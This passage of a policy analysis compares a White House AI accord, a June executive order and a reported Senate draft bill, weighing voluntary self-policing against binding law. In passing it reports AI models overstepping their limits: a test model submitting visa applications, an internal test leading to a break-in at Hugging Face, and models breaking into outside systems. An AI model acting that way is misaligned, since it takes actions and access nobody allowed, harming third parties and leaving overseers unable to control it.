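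The remaining possible explanation is pressure from officials. On October 4, Trump named the leaders of the task force, the Super Intelligence Force or SI Force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs include Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor; and Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence.

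Its first "action" concerned Anthropic. One of the company's test models had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The leaders then warned all AI companies, without stating a penalty, that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They also objected to delayed notification and assigned Michael to build a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and other problems early.

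Officials can hurt a company that annoys them. The government buys AI services, and in June the Commerce Department used other powers to restrict two of Anthropic's models. The Federal Trade Commission can also sue companies for deceiving consumers, and it has treated broken privacy promises as deception. Ferguson could in theory try the same with a broken safety promise. The case would be weak, because the accord is so general that a company could argue that almost any monitoring counts as a control.

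This kind of enforcement is unpredictable. A company on good terms with the White House might miss a deadline without consequences, while one on bad terms might face a harsh response to a minor lapse. Anthropic had particular reason to worry about this. A law with a fixed procedure and a right of appeal would have protected it better than the accord did.

The table compares the two voluntary arrangements with the Senate draft that Reuters described.

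| Question | June executive order | White House accord | Senate draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it create a legal duty for developers? | No | No | Yes, a duty of care |
| What can the government examine? | New models for up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | No right to examine models | Proof of precautions and the products themselves, on request |
| Who can stop a release? | The developer | The developer | The government, subject to a court challenge |
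| Does it cover models still in training? | The review comes shortly before release | Yes | The reported blocking power covers releases |
| Does it limit state laws? | Not by itself | No | Yes, on certain risks |
| Can the public read it? | The order, but as of October 6 not the framework | Yes | No |
| How could it end? | A president revokes it | The signers ignore it | Congress repeals or changes it |

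### The case for and against voluntary agreements

Speed is the best argument for the accord. The companies signed it less than four weeks after Coxon's resignation and agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing. Even if Congress had passed the FRONTIER Act or the SAFE AI Act in September, the accord's auditors could have started well before the outside checks in either bill.

The accord is also easier to change. If auditors find that a common test is useless, the companies can agree on a better one at their next meeting, without waiting for a rulemaking or a vote. Because the accord covers training as well as deployment, it applies to internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Reaching the accord did not require giving up any state law.

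However, the companies that most need checking are free to do the least. Under the accord, a bad safety report goes to the company's own directors, who also have to think about its revenue. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI already had people who noticed the problem but lacked someone who could make the executives listen. An independent board committee might do that, but an outside body with legal power would be more reliable, because the executives could not overrule it.

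The secrecy complaint is fair for the June framework but not for the text of the accord, which anyone can read. It is unclear whether the public will learn anything from the auditors. The four layers send their reports to the board committee, and a roadmap for controls describes plans rather than results. If a company disclosed only that it had hired an auditor, outsiders could not tell a demanding audit from a lenient one.

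Voluntary arrangements also depend on who is president. Joe Biden had ordered AI companies to share safety test results with the government, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, the AFP story in Aletihad noted. Another president could revoke the June order just as quickly. The accord might outlast Trump if the companies found it useful, but the SI Force presumably would not, and without the task force nobody outside the companies would set dates.

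The six companies that signed the accord agreed to develop standards together, but only Congress can exempt rivals from antitrust law if those standards start to slow their products down. Other companies that build frontier models are also under no obligation to join. The six may therefore have a reason to want a law later, because they would already have paid for auditors and a law would impose the same cost on their competitors.

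### What the signers and senators did next

The accord says that codifying its measures in "laws or regulations" may eventually make sense, although the companies committed to them with or without a law. Huang signed the accord two weeks after saying that no new laws were needed, so this line is hardly a strong request for legislation. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks, in contrast, celebrated it on X as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump's leadership, Basu wrote.

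Anthropic kept pursuing binding legislation despite signing a voluntary pact. It was still promoting its own bill in October, and Amodei outlined a stricter one in an essay on November 30. OpenAI and Google helped set the December dates, but that does not show whether they had stopped asking Congress for more. OpenAI had argued in September that companies could introduce safeguards without waiting for a federal framework and that Congress should still write one. Hiring an auditor is consistent with both claims.

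The White House showed less interest in the codification clause. When the SI Force adopted its charter on October 15, it gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". But participants did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and cited by Stan. The 120 days end in mid-February 2027, so the task force could finish its main work after the new Congress starts and after its own first deadlines for the companies pass.

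Cruz had said that any markup of the Senate draft would have to come in the lame duck session. By then the draft was competing with the revised FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, all written by other members of Congress. Each is stricter than the reported Senate draft in at least one way that Democrats cared about, which would have made it harder for Klobuchar to recruit Democratic cosponsors for the September terms.

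Even with a deal among the three senators, passing the draft in December would have required the committee to hold its markup, Thune to find time on the Senate floor, and the House to pass the same text before the session ended. The House speaker had offered no legislation in September, and the president, who would have had to sign the bill, considered the accord sufficient.

If the senators return to the draft in January, they will have new evidence. By then the six companies should have named their auditors, and some may have published their roadmaps. Companies that meet the dates and let outsiders see serious findings would strengthen Trump's case for self-policing. Cantwell could cite a missed deadline, or an audit that nobody outside the company can read, as an argument against optional testing.
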